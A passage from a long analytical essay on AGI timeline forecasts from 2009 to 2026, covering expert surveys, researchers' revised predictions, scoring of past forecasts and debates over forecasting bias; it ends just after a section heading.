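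Wording also makes it hard to say whether forecasts got later between 2013 and 2016. AI Impacts worded one version of its question almost exactly as Müller and Bostrom had, except for the definition, and the median answer was 2057. The organisers were surprised to see a later date after so much progress in machine learning, but less so on reflection. They had tightened the definition, partly because they feared people took the old one to mean a fairly low level of performance. Such a change can easily hide a shift of the size AlexNet might have caused. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, also warns that other ways of framing a question produce substantially different results.

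### When Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

Geoffrey Hinton had more reason than almost anyone to shorten his timeline in 2012, but he apparently didn't. In November 2015, three years after AlexNet's win, the New Yorker journalist Raffi Khatchadourian reported a conversation in which Hinton, then working part-time at Google, said that human-level AI would come no sooner than 2070. That was later than the median date of any group in Müller and Bostrom's survey.

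Hinton changed his mind in the spring of 2023. When he left Google that May, he told the New York Times that he had once thought human-level AI was 30 to 50 years away or even further, but no longer did. He soon changed his estimate to 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. The dates of these statements suggest a fairly sudden revision, and language models seem to have caused it. *The Cracks Start in 2027*, by the blogger gcoleman86, repeats both ranges without dating them, so readers could easily assume that his views shifted gradually.

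Yoshua Bengio also revised his forecast in 2023. That July, he told a US Senate subcommittee that he and Hinton had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could arrive within two decades, and possibly within a few years. The older forecast fits the long-term goal he and LeCun described in 2007. His earlier writing contains no similar revision in response to AlexNet.

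Shane Legg's forecast hardly changed. Before the 2012 contest, he had committed to a date in the late 2020s, and in an October 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel he still gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. Deep learning's success was roughly what he had expected, so it gave him little reason to revise his forecast.

These three were not a random sample, and people who announce a change of mind are easier to find than those who don't. But if AlexNet had persuaded researchers in general that human-level AI was close, one would expect Geoffrey Hinton, whose laboratory built the network, to have been persuaded first.

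### What Google paid for

Companies reacted to the contest much faster than forecasters did. Google bought Hinton's company in March 2013, two months before the most-cited authors gave Müller and Bostrom a date of 2050 for human-level AI. The company had three people and no product, and Google paid $44 million for it, or almost $15 million per person. Google also bought DeepMind in January 2014, for $400 million or more according to press reports at the time. That was about a hundred times what DeepMind had been worth when Thiel invested in 2010.

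The first purchase is weak evidence about timelines. Google ran an image search engine and stored its users' photographs, so a network that recognises objects was useful to it whether human-level AI would arrive in 2030 or never. Google was also buying scarce skills that its competitors wanted. Someone with Hinton's timeline could have approved the deal for these reasons.

Google's purchase of DeepMind is harder to explain this way, since DeepMind said it was building general intelligence and had little to sell. But Google didn't need to expect AGI soon to buy it. If Google saw a 1% chance that DeepMind would one day be worth $50 billion to it, that chance alone would have justified paying $500 million. The price could also have reflected the value of DeepMind's research team, which was strong by then.

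The purchases show that deep learning had become valuable within 18 months of the contest, and that an openly stated AGI goal no longer deterred a large company. They also gave both groups far more computing power than a university or start-up could afford, which mattered for later progress. But neither Google nor the sellers published a forecast with the deals, so the purchases can't replace the missing before-and-after survey.

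### Forecasts in 2026

The latest large survey's 50% date of 2042 is close to the 2040 that Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave after the contest, but it is for a much stricter standard. Other forecasts published in 2026 disagree widely. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had published on AI or machine learning. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% said that AGI already existed, another 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five. The poll defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not originally trained for, which is a much lower standard than doing every task. Even so, 52.4% thought a fundamental breakthrough was still necessary.

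The AI Futures Project, a small group known for a 2025 scenario called *AI 2027*, has some of the shortest timelines. Its forecasters predict when there will be a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers if it could keep only one or the other. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave this a 50% chance before 2029. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all of them now thought it likely in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. They changed their forecast after an outside estimate that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate. A machine that excels at AI research, which is one profession, would not automatically meet the surveys' definition of HLMI.

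The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of experts about specific effects and achievements of AI. Portfolio reports that these experts expect generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median estimate is 10%. But the median expert expects far less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the median expert thinks AI will be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040.

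The panel's experts disagree widely. In 2025 the institute asked how likely AI was to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous math problems, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% and another quarter at 30%. None of these answers is a date for human-level AI, so they can't be compared directly with the surveys.

Expert forecasts may also have been too cautious. Todd (2026) argues in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI experts underestimated progress over the previous 18 months, and that superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it even more.

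## How have the forecasts and projects of 2009–2012 held up?

Some of the dates people named in these years have passed without their predictions coming true. OpenCog's roadmap put full human-level AGI in 2019–2021, and six of the 123 people who answered at AI@50 expected machines to simulate every aspect of human intelligence by 2016. Most other forecasters gave probabilities, and their 50% dates are still to come. Their shorter-term predictions are easier to check, and Shane Legg made several.

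### Legg's shorter-term predictions

In December 2009 Legg expected the fastest supercomputer to reach about 10¹⁸ calculations per second by 2020. At the end of 2020 Japan's Fugaku held the record on LINPACK, the benchmark he used, at 4.4 × 10¹⁷. The record speed had grown about 250-fold since late 2009, while his prediction required about 570-fold growth. The US machine Frontier passed 10¹⁸ in May 2022, roughly two years later than he expected.

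Legg also expected the fastest machine to approach 10²⁰ calculations per second before 2030. He will probably miss on his own benchmark, LINPACK, which uses 64-bit arithmetic. The record in late 2025 was only 1.8 × 10¹⁸. But neural networks can learn with much less precise numbers, and at 16-bit precision AI developers had that much computing power about five years early. An Nvidia H100 chip can do nearly 10¹⁵ 16-bit calculations per second, and xAI's Colossus data centre had 100,000 of these chips in 2024, which gives a theoretical peak of about 10²⁰.

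Legg made a bolder guess about algorithms, that within ten years machine learning would produce "hierarchical temporal generative models" powerful enough to fill the role of the cortex. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a network trained to predict the next piece of a text. It had many layers (hierarchical), handled sequences (temporal) and could write passages of its own (generative). It was a transformer, a network design that Google researchers had introduced in 2017, and did not come from any of the methods Legg had listed. It is doubtful that GPT-2's successors fill the role of the cortex, but the guess was one of the period's best descriptions of the kind of model that would matter.

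Legg had predicted a "proto-AGI" by 31 December 2019. By then, separate programs had learned to recognise images and speech, to write text and to turn a Rubik's cube with a robot hand, but nobody had combined these abilities in one system. DeepMind came close in May 2022 with Gato, a single network that used the same weights for 604 tasks. It could caption pictures, hold a simple conversation, play Atari games and stack blocks with a real robot arm, but it couldn't process sound and usually needed extra training for an unfamiliar task. Google's Gemini models, announced in December 2023, took in sound as well as text and images, and a version that controlled robots followed in March 2025.

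Legg's forecast was therefore too early by more than two years if Gato counts, and by about five if it doesn't. DeepMind could perhaps have built something like Gato in 2019, since the transformer already existed, but Legg's forecast was about what he would see.

Marcus Hutter's hope of a single algorithm that could learn arcade games by trial and error came true in December 2013, when DeepMind presented a program, later known as DQN, that learned seven Atari games from the pixels and the score. One of them was Pong, which the AGI roadmap had described as perhaps too hard for a first task. By 2015 DQN had learned 49 games, with the same settings for every game, and in 2020 a successor beat the standard human score on all 57 games in the usual set.

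Hutter had expected a variant of the AIXI approximation to do this. DQN instead combined a convolutional network, the same kind as AlexNet, with Q-learning, one of the methods Legg thought the brain might use. Joel Veness, who had led the work on the AIXI approximation, co-wrote the 2015 paper. Legg's sign that human-level AI was close also required a machine to apply what it had learned in one game to another. DQN did not do this, because it trained a separate network for each game.

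### The AGI-09 milestones

The 21 people polled at the 2009 AGI conference gave dates for three milestones that machines have now reached or approached.

| Milestone | 10% date | 50% date | Nearest result by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-grade school exam | 2020 | 2030 | Models passed much harder exams by 2023 |
| Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | Models passed a five-minute version in 2025 |
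| Nobel-quality research | 2020 | 2045 | A mathematician and an AI model proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 |

The clearest case is the poll's third-grade exam. In 2019 a program called Aristo scored over 90% on the text-only multiple-choice questions of an eighth-grade science exam, and in 2023 GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam.

The best evidence on the Turing test comes from an experiment that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, published in March 2025. They recruited 284 people, some students and some paid online participants. An interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. Interrogators who can't tell the difference should choose the program about half the time.

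The judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, significantly more often than they chose the real person. Meta's LLaMa 3.1 scored 56%, which is not clearly different from chance. Both had instructions to play a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. With only a basic instruction, the models scored 36% and 38%, respectively. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, scored 23%.

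The experiment meets the standard that Alan Turing described in 1950, when he wrote of five minutes of questioning. It doesn't settle the AGI-09 forecast, because the poll's organisers had a one-hour conversation in mind. Half of the experiment's conversations had eight messages or fewer. Some interrogators also seem to have been easy to fool, since nearly a quarter of interrogators took ELIZA, a program with no understanding of language, for a person. In 2002, Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet on a much harder version of the test, in which each judge interviews each candidate for two hours. Kurzweil has until 2029 to win the bet.

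Even with a longer test, it would be unclear what a pass means. Jones and Bergen treat the result mainly as a measure of how humanlike a program seems, and of whether it could replace a person in a short conversation without anyone noticing. That ability has obvious uses for fraud, but small talk does not test many of the skills employers pay for.

The research milestone is the most surprising, because the AGI-09 participants thought it was the furthest away of the three. The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of a function that describes how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each logical step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge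 solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations behind Lean and its main library certified the proof a day later, after running it through several independent checkers.

Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but few results would have a better claim to being Nobel-level than a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It is harder to say how much of the work the machine did. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his knowledge of some of the mathematics. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not decided whether to pay, because it wrote its rules before such collaborations were possible. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understood the proof.

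Other results from the same weeks are less secure. Inc. Russia describes an 83-page paper on quantum gravity that a physicist wrote with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and a proposal for describing particle physics on a grid of points. Physicists were still debating the paper, and the proposal needed more work before anyone could use it. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes all this work enthusiastically, but adds that human researchers still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies.

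If all three results count, they came in the order of the median dates, but within about seven years instead of the fifteen forecast, and each came well before its 50% date. In that case the AGI-09 group was too cautious, although it consisted largely of enthusiasts. Its minority views have also held up well. One participant thought language processing alone might be enough to pass the school exam. Two others warned that a machine would have to hide its abilities or fake human quirks to pass the Turing test, and the models in San Diego did far better when told to play a part. One of those two expected Nobel-level science to come before a machine passed the Turing test, which may prove correct if only an hour-long conversation counts.

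### Passed and future dates

It is too early to judge the 50% dates for human-level AI, which fall after 2026 in all the polls of the period. The first rough check will come in 2030, because nearly half of those polled at the 2011 AGI conference expected AGI before then (AI Impacts, 2018).

Many of the 10% dates have passed, including the 2022 of Müller and Bostrom's respondents and the 2018 that Legg gave in his 2011 interview. This counts very little against them. Suppose a more sceptical colleague of Legg's had given only a 1% chance by 2018. She gave a 99% chance that the year would pass without human-level AI and he gave 90%, so the evidence favours her by:

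99% / 90% = 1.1

The entry on Shane Legg at AGIRecord, a website that tracks AGI predictions, gives 2018 as his predicted date for AGI and lists the prediction as incorrect because the year passed. In the interview the entry cites, Legg gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. The entry also attributes a sentence to him that doesn't appear in the interview.

### Scoring two forecasts

One forecast can do better than another even before their 50% dates arrive, if it gave more probability to what has happened so far. Legg's blog forecast and the combined answers to Müller and Bostrom's survey are useful to compare because Legg's forecast was early and confident, while the survey's was later and vaguer.

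Legg's forecast was a log-normal curve with a median of about 16.9 years from the start of 2010. By the end of 2026, 17 years will have gone by, so almost exactly half of his probability has been used up. For the survey, the simplest method is to draw a straight line between its 10% date of 2022 and its 50% date of 2040:

10% + 40% × (2026 − 2022) / (2040 − 2022) ≈ 19%

Legg gave a 50% chance that human-level AI would not arrive by the end of 2026, and the survey curve gives an 81% chance. If it hasn't arrived by then, that result favors the survey's forecast over Legg's by a factor of 1.6. The table shows how the two forecasts compare if human-level AI then arrives in 2030 or in 2045.

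| | Legg's blog forecast | 2012–2013 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Probability used up by the end of 2026 | 50% | 19% |
| Chance given to arrival during 2030 | 4.8% | 2.2% |
| Chance given to arrival by the end of 2030 | 73% | 28% |
| Chance given to arrival during 2045 | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| Chance given to arrival by the end of 2045 | 98% | 56% |

If human-level AI arrives in 2030, Legg's forecast will have done better than the survey, since it gave that year about twice the probability, even though his most likely year was 2025. If it arrives in 2045, the survey will have done better, with more than three times his probability for that year, because he gave only a 2% chance of it taking that long. His 2011 interview answers, with a 90% date of 2050, would do much better in that case. A straight line between the last two dates he gave there puts 1.8% on 2045, more than the survey does.

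The comparison assumes both forecasts were about the same event. Müller and Bostrom's respondents estimated when a machine could do most human professions, while Legg wrote only of "roughly human level AGI". Someone who thinks such a machine already exists, as some prominent people did by late 2026, would also reject the first row.

### The dispute over whether AGI exists

On 22 November 2026, two days after the announcement about the Riemann hypothesis, Elon Musk wrote that undeniable superintelligence had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that he did not say which model he meant or offer specific evidence. Yann LeCun answered within hours that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. He added that robots could not match what an untrained eight-year-old can do.

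Musk was claiming more than AGI. Müller and Bostrom had also asked how soon machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions once they could do those professions. The median respondent gave only a 10% chance of this within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. LeCun's examples are a good answer to a claim about most professions, since many of them involve driving, lifting or repairing things. They are less relevant to AGI defined as a range of intellectual tasks, because being unable to drive doesn't make a person less intelligent.

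DeepMind's founders take a position between the two. Legg said in September 2026 that it was premature to declare AGI achieved, although executives at Nvidia and OpenAI had recently done so, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. In the 2009 post with his forecast for 2025, he had predicted that when AGI did arrive, sceptics would deny it.

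He gives his reasons in Google DeepMind's podcast interview *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (December 2025). He defines "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. He said current models knew far more languages and facts than any person, but did not keep learning new skills over time, as a new employee must. They also reasoned unreliably about pictures. A model might not realise that a blue car is larger than a red one and only looks smaller because it is further away. It might also fail to count the lines meeting at one point of a network diagram.

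Legg proposed a test in two stages. First, the system would attempt thousands of cognitive tasks on which typical human performance is known, and a single failure would disqualify it. Then a team would have a month or two, with full access to the system's inner workings, to find something else that people can typically do but it can't. The second stage would deal with a weakness of ordinary benchmarks, which is that developers can train for them. But the test sets a demanding standard for "minimal" AGI, because few people could reach typical human performance on every one of several thousand tasks.

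Demis Hassabis sets an even higher bar, requiring the full range of human cognitive abilities. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) describes his "Einstein Test", in which a system trained only on knowledge from before 1911 would have to arrive at general relativity by itself. The Riemann proof would not be enough, because Alpöge started from a famous problem that mathematicians had already stated exactly. In October 2026 Hassabis expected AGI in 2028 or 2029. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that he still saw gaps in continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning.

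Which forecasters of 2009–2012 look right depends on these differences. Alexander Kruel eventually asked his interviewees about a machine as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. After November 2026 someone could argue that this has nearly happened, nine years before their median date, which would make them look much too cautious. By Müller and Bostrom's definition it clearly hasn't, so forecasts that used that definition have not yet been tested. Even in software, where AI is strongest, Legg forecast in the podcast that a job for 100 engineers might need 20 in a few years, and he did not expect robots to replace plumbers soon.

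### Has Legg really kept his forecast?

Legg is often praised for repeating the same date since 2011. In the December 2025 interview he said of minimal AGI that "it could be one year, it could be five years", and guessed about two years. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* gives his estimate as 50% by 2028 and says he expects full AGI, which would match the most exceptional human achievements, three to six years after minimal AGI. He was still "comfortable" with the 50% in September 2026. By late November he had raised it to 65%, according to Inc. Russia.

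But a forecaster who keeps a date fixed while the years go by is changing the forecast. Every year without AGI removes some of the early possibilities, and the probability that remains moves later. Under his original curve, the chance of arrival by the end of 2028 was 63%. If AGI has not arrived by some earlier date, the chance becomes:

(63% − share already used up) / (100% − share already used up)

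| Date | What Legg said | What his original curve implies |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 50% | 49% |
| December 2025 | 50% | 35% |
| September 2026 | 50% | 28% |
| November 2026 | 65% | 26% |

Legg's forecast in 2023 was almost unchanged from 2011. He also said he would not be surprised if AGI hadn't arrived by the end of the decade, as IT之家's *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI* reports. Since then he has become considerably more optimistic than he was in his 2011 forecast. That is a reasonable response to three years of rapid progress, but an arrival in 2028 would count more in favor of his 2026 forecast than his 2011 one.

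### What became of the early projects

DeepMind became one of the leading AI companies. In 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, the deep learning project that Andrew Ng had helped start, and the combined laboratory develops Gemini. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. In September 2026 the laboratory opened an institute for public discussion of AGI (Curi, 2026, *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*).

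DeepMind's original methods had mixed success. Learning from rewards worked well in games. DeepMind's *The road to AGI* presents trial and error as a possible route to general intelligence, citing MuZero, which mastered Go, chess and Atari games without being given the rules. But Gemini first learns by predicting huge amounts of text and other data, and is then trained with rewards to improve its reasoning and behaviour. The closest ancestor of that first stage from 2010–2012 is the network Ilya Sutskever trained to predict the next character of a text. HMAX, the brain-inspired vision program that Hassabis admired in 2010, played no comparable part. The brain gave DeepMind's founders a good reason to persist with reinforcement learning, but they did not arrive at their general system by working out the brain's algorithms one by one.

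Vicarious finally published its method for solving CAPTCHAs in *Science* in 2017. The method needed far fewer training examples than a deep network, so the company's claim had substance despite the earlier secrecy. Vicarious turned to industrial robots, and Intrinsic, a robotics company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, bought it in 2022. Vicarious co-founder Dileep George joined DeepMind, where Hutter had moved in 2019, so DeepMind ended up with people from three of the period's rival approaches to general intelligence.

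Numenta stayed independent. It used what it had learned about sparseness to make ordinary neural networks run faster, and in 2024 Jeff Hawkins launched the Thousand Brains Project to continue work on a brain-based alternative to deep learning. Neither hierarchical temporal memory nor its successors have produced a system that can do as wide a range of tasks as a current language model.

Ben Goertzel is still working on OpenCog. He founded the company SingularityNET in 2017, and his collaborators have been rebuilding the system as OpenCog Hyperon. The leading AI models don't use OpenCog's code or its store of knowledge. Goertzel had also hoped that different methods would help each other where one got stuck, and that idea has done better than the software. In the work on the Riemann hypothesis, a neural network searched for the argument, and a logical proof checker not trained on data caught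 the mistakes.

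## Why do AI timeline forecasts go wrong?

In 2012, the year AlexNet won, Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute studied past predictions of human-level AI in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. They used 257 predictions about AI, made since 1950, that two Singularity Institute researchers had collected. Of these, 95 gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities.

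Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the 50% date if there was one and the midpoint if the predictor had given a range. Some statements required judgement. For example, "within thirty years", said in 2000, could mean 2030 or any time up to then, with a midpoint of 2015.

The predictions often differed by fifty years or so. Of the 62 labelled as expert, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 others (39%). Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else, and that recent forecasts probably had the same faults as the failed ones. They also tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them from death. They rejected the theory because only 12 of 55 predictions (22%) fell within five years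 of the predictor's expected death.

Psychological research on expertise had led Armstrong and Sotala to expect AI timeline forecasts to be poor. Experts judge best when they do similar tasks repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, but someone who predicts human-level AI for 2045 may never find out. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished "grind" from "insight". People can often estimate how long a project will take if it mostly needs work and money, but they can't predict when someone will have a new idea. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a major problem.

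### What survived a spreadsheet error

The comparison between experts and non-experts was mistaken. Grace (2016) pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the published spreadsheet did not record who was an expert. It had eight columns for how a predictor had arrived at a date, and Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread one of them, "expert authority", which marked unexplained appeals to expert judgement. AI researchers who gave reasons could therefore be counted as non-experts, as Hutter and Goertzel were, while the journalist Brad Darrach was counted as an expert. Kurzweil, Schmidhuber and three others were in both groups.

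Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the predictor's field.

| Group | Predictions 10–25 years ahead | Predictions over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups are small, but their forecasts differ. The cluster around twenty years comes mainly from AGI researchers and futurists, and is much weaker among other AI researchers.

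Sotala (2016), in a post also titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction but argued that the overall conclusion still stood. Experts disagree widely, many past predictions have failed, and research on expertise gives little reason to expect experts to predict AI timelines well. The disagreement is the best evidence, because if one expert says 2030 and another says 2080, at least one will be wrong by 25 years or more.

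The resemblance between failed AI predictions and the whole collection of predictions doesn't show that recent forecasters repeat old mistakes. A prediction could only have failed by 2012 if its date had already passed. A 1990 prediction that AI would arrive in 2005 counts as a failure, but a prediction of 2050 can't yet, however bad the reasoning behind it. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains that the failures are therefore disproportionately early predictions with short timelines.

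A better test is whether the expected date keeps receding. If everyone had been aiming at the same date, later predictors would have expected shorter waits. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version of the collection with 65 predictions. The correlation between the year of a prediction and the wait it predicted was 0.13, so later predictors did not expect a shorter wait. But this test is weak because most of the predictions were made within twenty years of each other.

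The six predictions from before 1980 were all shorter than the median wait of 30 years. If each had an even chance of being shorter, the chance of getting six in a row would be:

(1/2)⁶ ≈ 1.6%

These six may reflect who made public statements more than what researchers believed. Donald Michie surveyed 67 computer scientists in 1972. Their median estimate put human-level AI 50 years away, and fewer than a third expected it by 1992. AI Impacts notes that this conflicts with the common view that early predictions were shockingly optimistic. In more recent data, too, surveys gave dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people.

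### Optimists choose the field

People who think AGI is possible soon are more likely to work on it and attend its conferences, so a poll at such a conference will give early dates even if nobody there knows more than other researchers. Suppose 900 equally well-informed students fall into three groups of 300, which expect human-level AI in 2030, 2050 and 2090. If 30% of the first group, 10% of the second and 5% of the third go into AGI research, the field gets 90, 30 and 15 of them. The median forecast among these 135 people is 2030, while among the 765 who chose something else it is still 2050.

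The real groups differ by about as much as those in this example. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives a median date of 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers, based on predictions made since 2000. Grace's *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* (2015) found that about 85% of AGI researchers gave an earlier date than the median AI researcher. These figures come from only 13 predictions by AGI researchers and 16 by others in AI. But Kruel's interviews show an even larger gap, with medians of 2031 for AGI researchers and 2062 for the others.

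Apart from selection, AGI researchers may have given earlier dates because people tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, or because they knew something that others didn't. Grace considered whether the distribution of the dates could show which explanation was right, but all three would produce similar curves. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* estimates that the bias is at most about two decades between AGI researchers and the rest of AI, and several more decades between AI researchers and everyone else. About 80% of the surveys AI Impacts knew of targeted AI or AGI researchers, so it concluded that the published forecasts were probably decades too early.

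That correction has not done well so far. Participants in the 2009 AGI conference poll gave 2045 for Nobel-quality research, and adding two decades would have made it 2065. If the proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts, even 2045 was too late. Since 2016, machine-learning researchers have also moved towards the AGI researchers' dates, rather than the reverse. Selection can explain why a group is more optimistic than its colleagues, but the colleagues may still be wrong.

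### Forecasting without knowing the method

The surprise in 2012 suggests an argument against AI timelines in general. Most vision researchers did not foresee, even a year ahead, which method would win a contest in their own field. Human-level AI may need several new methods, spread over decades. If experts can't predict the next of these methods, they have no basis for estimating when the last one will arrive.

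One reply is that people can forecast what a technology will do without knowing how it will do it. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, held for decades while engineers repeatedly changed how they made chips. Armstrong and Sotala tested such trends by imagining slightly different histories and asking whether they would still have held. They thought Moore's law needed little more than a market economy and no major catastrophes.

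Ajeya Cotra applied this approach to human-level AI in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a charitable foundation. Scott Alexander (2023), in *Through a Glass Darkly*, summarises how it works. Cotra estimated how much computing power the human brain has, and how much more it would take to train an AI of that size. Nobody could afford such a training run in 2020, but computing gets cheaper every year and AI budgets grow. In simplified form:

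years to wait = log₂(cost today / largest budget today) / (halvings of the cost per year + doublings of the budget per year)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the run would cost $1 trillion today and the largest budget is $1 billion. If the cost halves every two and a half years and the budget doubles at the same rate, the gap closes in:

log₂(1,000) / (0.4 + 0.4) ≈ 12.5 years

If the brain estimate is too low by a factor of 1,000, the wait becomes 25 years. The method's main attraction is that such a large error delays the date by only 12.5 years. But the method works only if computing power is all that's missing. Armstrong and Sotala had complained that people who predicted AI from Moore's law often failed to show that no new insights were needed.

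Cotra did argue for it at length, and AlexNet supports her to some extent, since a method from the 1980s started winning once it had enough data and computing power. She calculated her date, but it still moved from 2052 in 2020 to 2040 two years later, partly because GPT models impressed her more than she expected, and partly because she corrected some of her inputs and lowered the bar for what counted.

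The reply is therefore convincing for quantities with a long record, such as the price of computing, but less convincing for human-level AI, because nobody has measured how much computing power that takes. But the original argument doesn't favour late dates, because a researcher who can't foresee the next method also can't rule out that someone will find it next year. So the surprise of 2012 is a reason to widen the range of forecast dates in both directions.

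### Picking the winner afterwards

Shane Legg's forecast is the usual example of computing trends predicting AI timelines well, since a date in the late 2020s now looks plausible to many people who would have dismissed it in 2010.

The trouble is that people noticed Legg's forecast because it came to look good. Suppose 30 forecasters know nothing and each picks a year at random between 2016 and 2075. Each has a 1 in 12 chance of landing in the five-year window around the true date, if that date isn't close to either end. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is:

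1 − (11/12)³⁰ ≈ 93%

A fair test of extrapolating from computing power would count everyone who tried it, not just a forecaster who happened to be right. Legg and Cotra both did, and Cotra's first date was about 25 years later than Legg's. They were not forecasting quite the same thing, but the growth of computing clearly doesn't determine a date by itself.

Legg's interim predictions are better evidence than the date he predicted for AGI, because he wrote them down in advance and some of their dates have passed. The results are mixed but show that he understood the field well, though they can't show that his method would have worked for somebody else. Legg himself says that AGI has not arrived, so his main forecast has not yet come true.

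### No fire alarm

Three years after AlexNet's public win, Hinton still did not expect human-level AI before 2070. Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that such reactions should be expected, because no event short of AGI itself will make it clear to everyone that AGI is near.

The title of Yudkowsky's essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" refers to a 1968 experiment in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students sitting alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks people hesitate because they don't want to look foolish, and that a fire alarm works by making it socially acceptable to leave. A breakthrough in AI is more like the smoke, because people can always argue about what it means.

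Yudkowsky gave examples of experts who were wrong shortly before a breakthrough. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and in 1942 he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky reasoned that if the people doing the work were that wrong, others in the field had even less chance of predicting a breakthrough. He thought AI researchers judged the distance to AGI by how hard their work felt with current tools, even though those tools improved quickly. He estimated that a graduate student in 2017 could do in a week almost anything the whole field could do with neural networks in 2012.

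At one conference, most of a panel of famous researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. Yudkowsky then asked them for the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One said a robot would not unload a dishwasher without breaking the dishes. The other said programs would not reach 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences whose pronouns can only be understood with common sense. Scores were then 50–60%, and a few months later a new program reached about 70%, still below the panellist's threshold but much closer to it. Yudkowsky took the silence to mean that the panel had no real model behind its confidence about the coming decades.

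The historical examples are the weakest part of his case, because he chose them for their outcome. Experts have also correctly called things distant, as he acknowledges, and the failed AI predictions expected success too early. Some people also recognized the evidence in 1939. Leo Szilard, who worked with Fermi, took a chain reaction seriously enough that year to help write Einstein's letter warning President Roosevelt about atomic bombs.

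A reader of the essay added a useful example of how an unchanging forecast can be reasonable. If someone rolls a 20-sided die until it shows a 1, the expected number of rolls still to come is:

1 / (1/20) = 20

The expected wait is the same before every roll of the die, including the last. If AGI depends on breakthroughs that arrive in a similar way, a good forecaster would keep predicting the same wait until it happened. Forecasts that keep putting AGI twenty years away may therefore reflect honest uncertainty as well as bad habits. There is also no sign beforehand that the next roll will be the last, which supports Yudkowsky's point about the lack of warning.

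Grace (2021) objected that real fire alarms don't work the way Yudkowsky describes. In a rerun of the smoke experiment, the group stayed in the room even though an alarm was ringing. She thinks people usually respond to danger as evidence accumulates, discussion spreads and a few risk embarrassment by speaking up early. A commenter on the LessWrong version of her essay, *Beyond fire alarms*, replied that Yudkowsky would probably agree that natural alarms are rare, and that this was what worried him.

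Events since 2017 fit parts of both views. The shorter timelines that Hinton, Bengio and many surveyed researchers gave in 2023 look more like the gradual process Grace described than Yudkowsky's expectation that opinion would stay much the same until very near the end. But Yudkowsky was right that breakthroughs would not settle the argument, as the dispute between Musk and LeCun in November 2026 showed.

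### Forecasts that have come due

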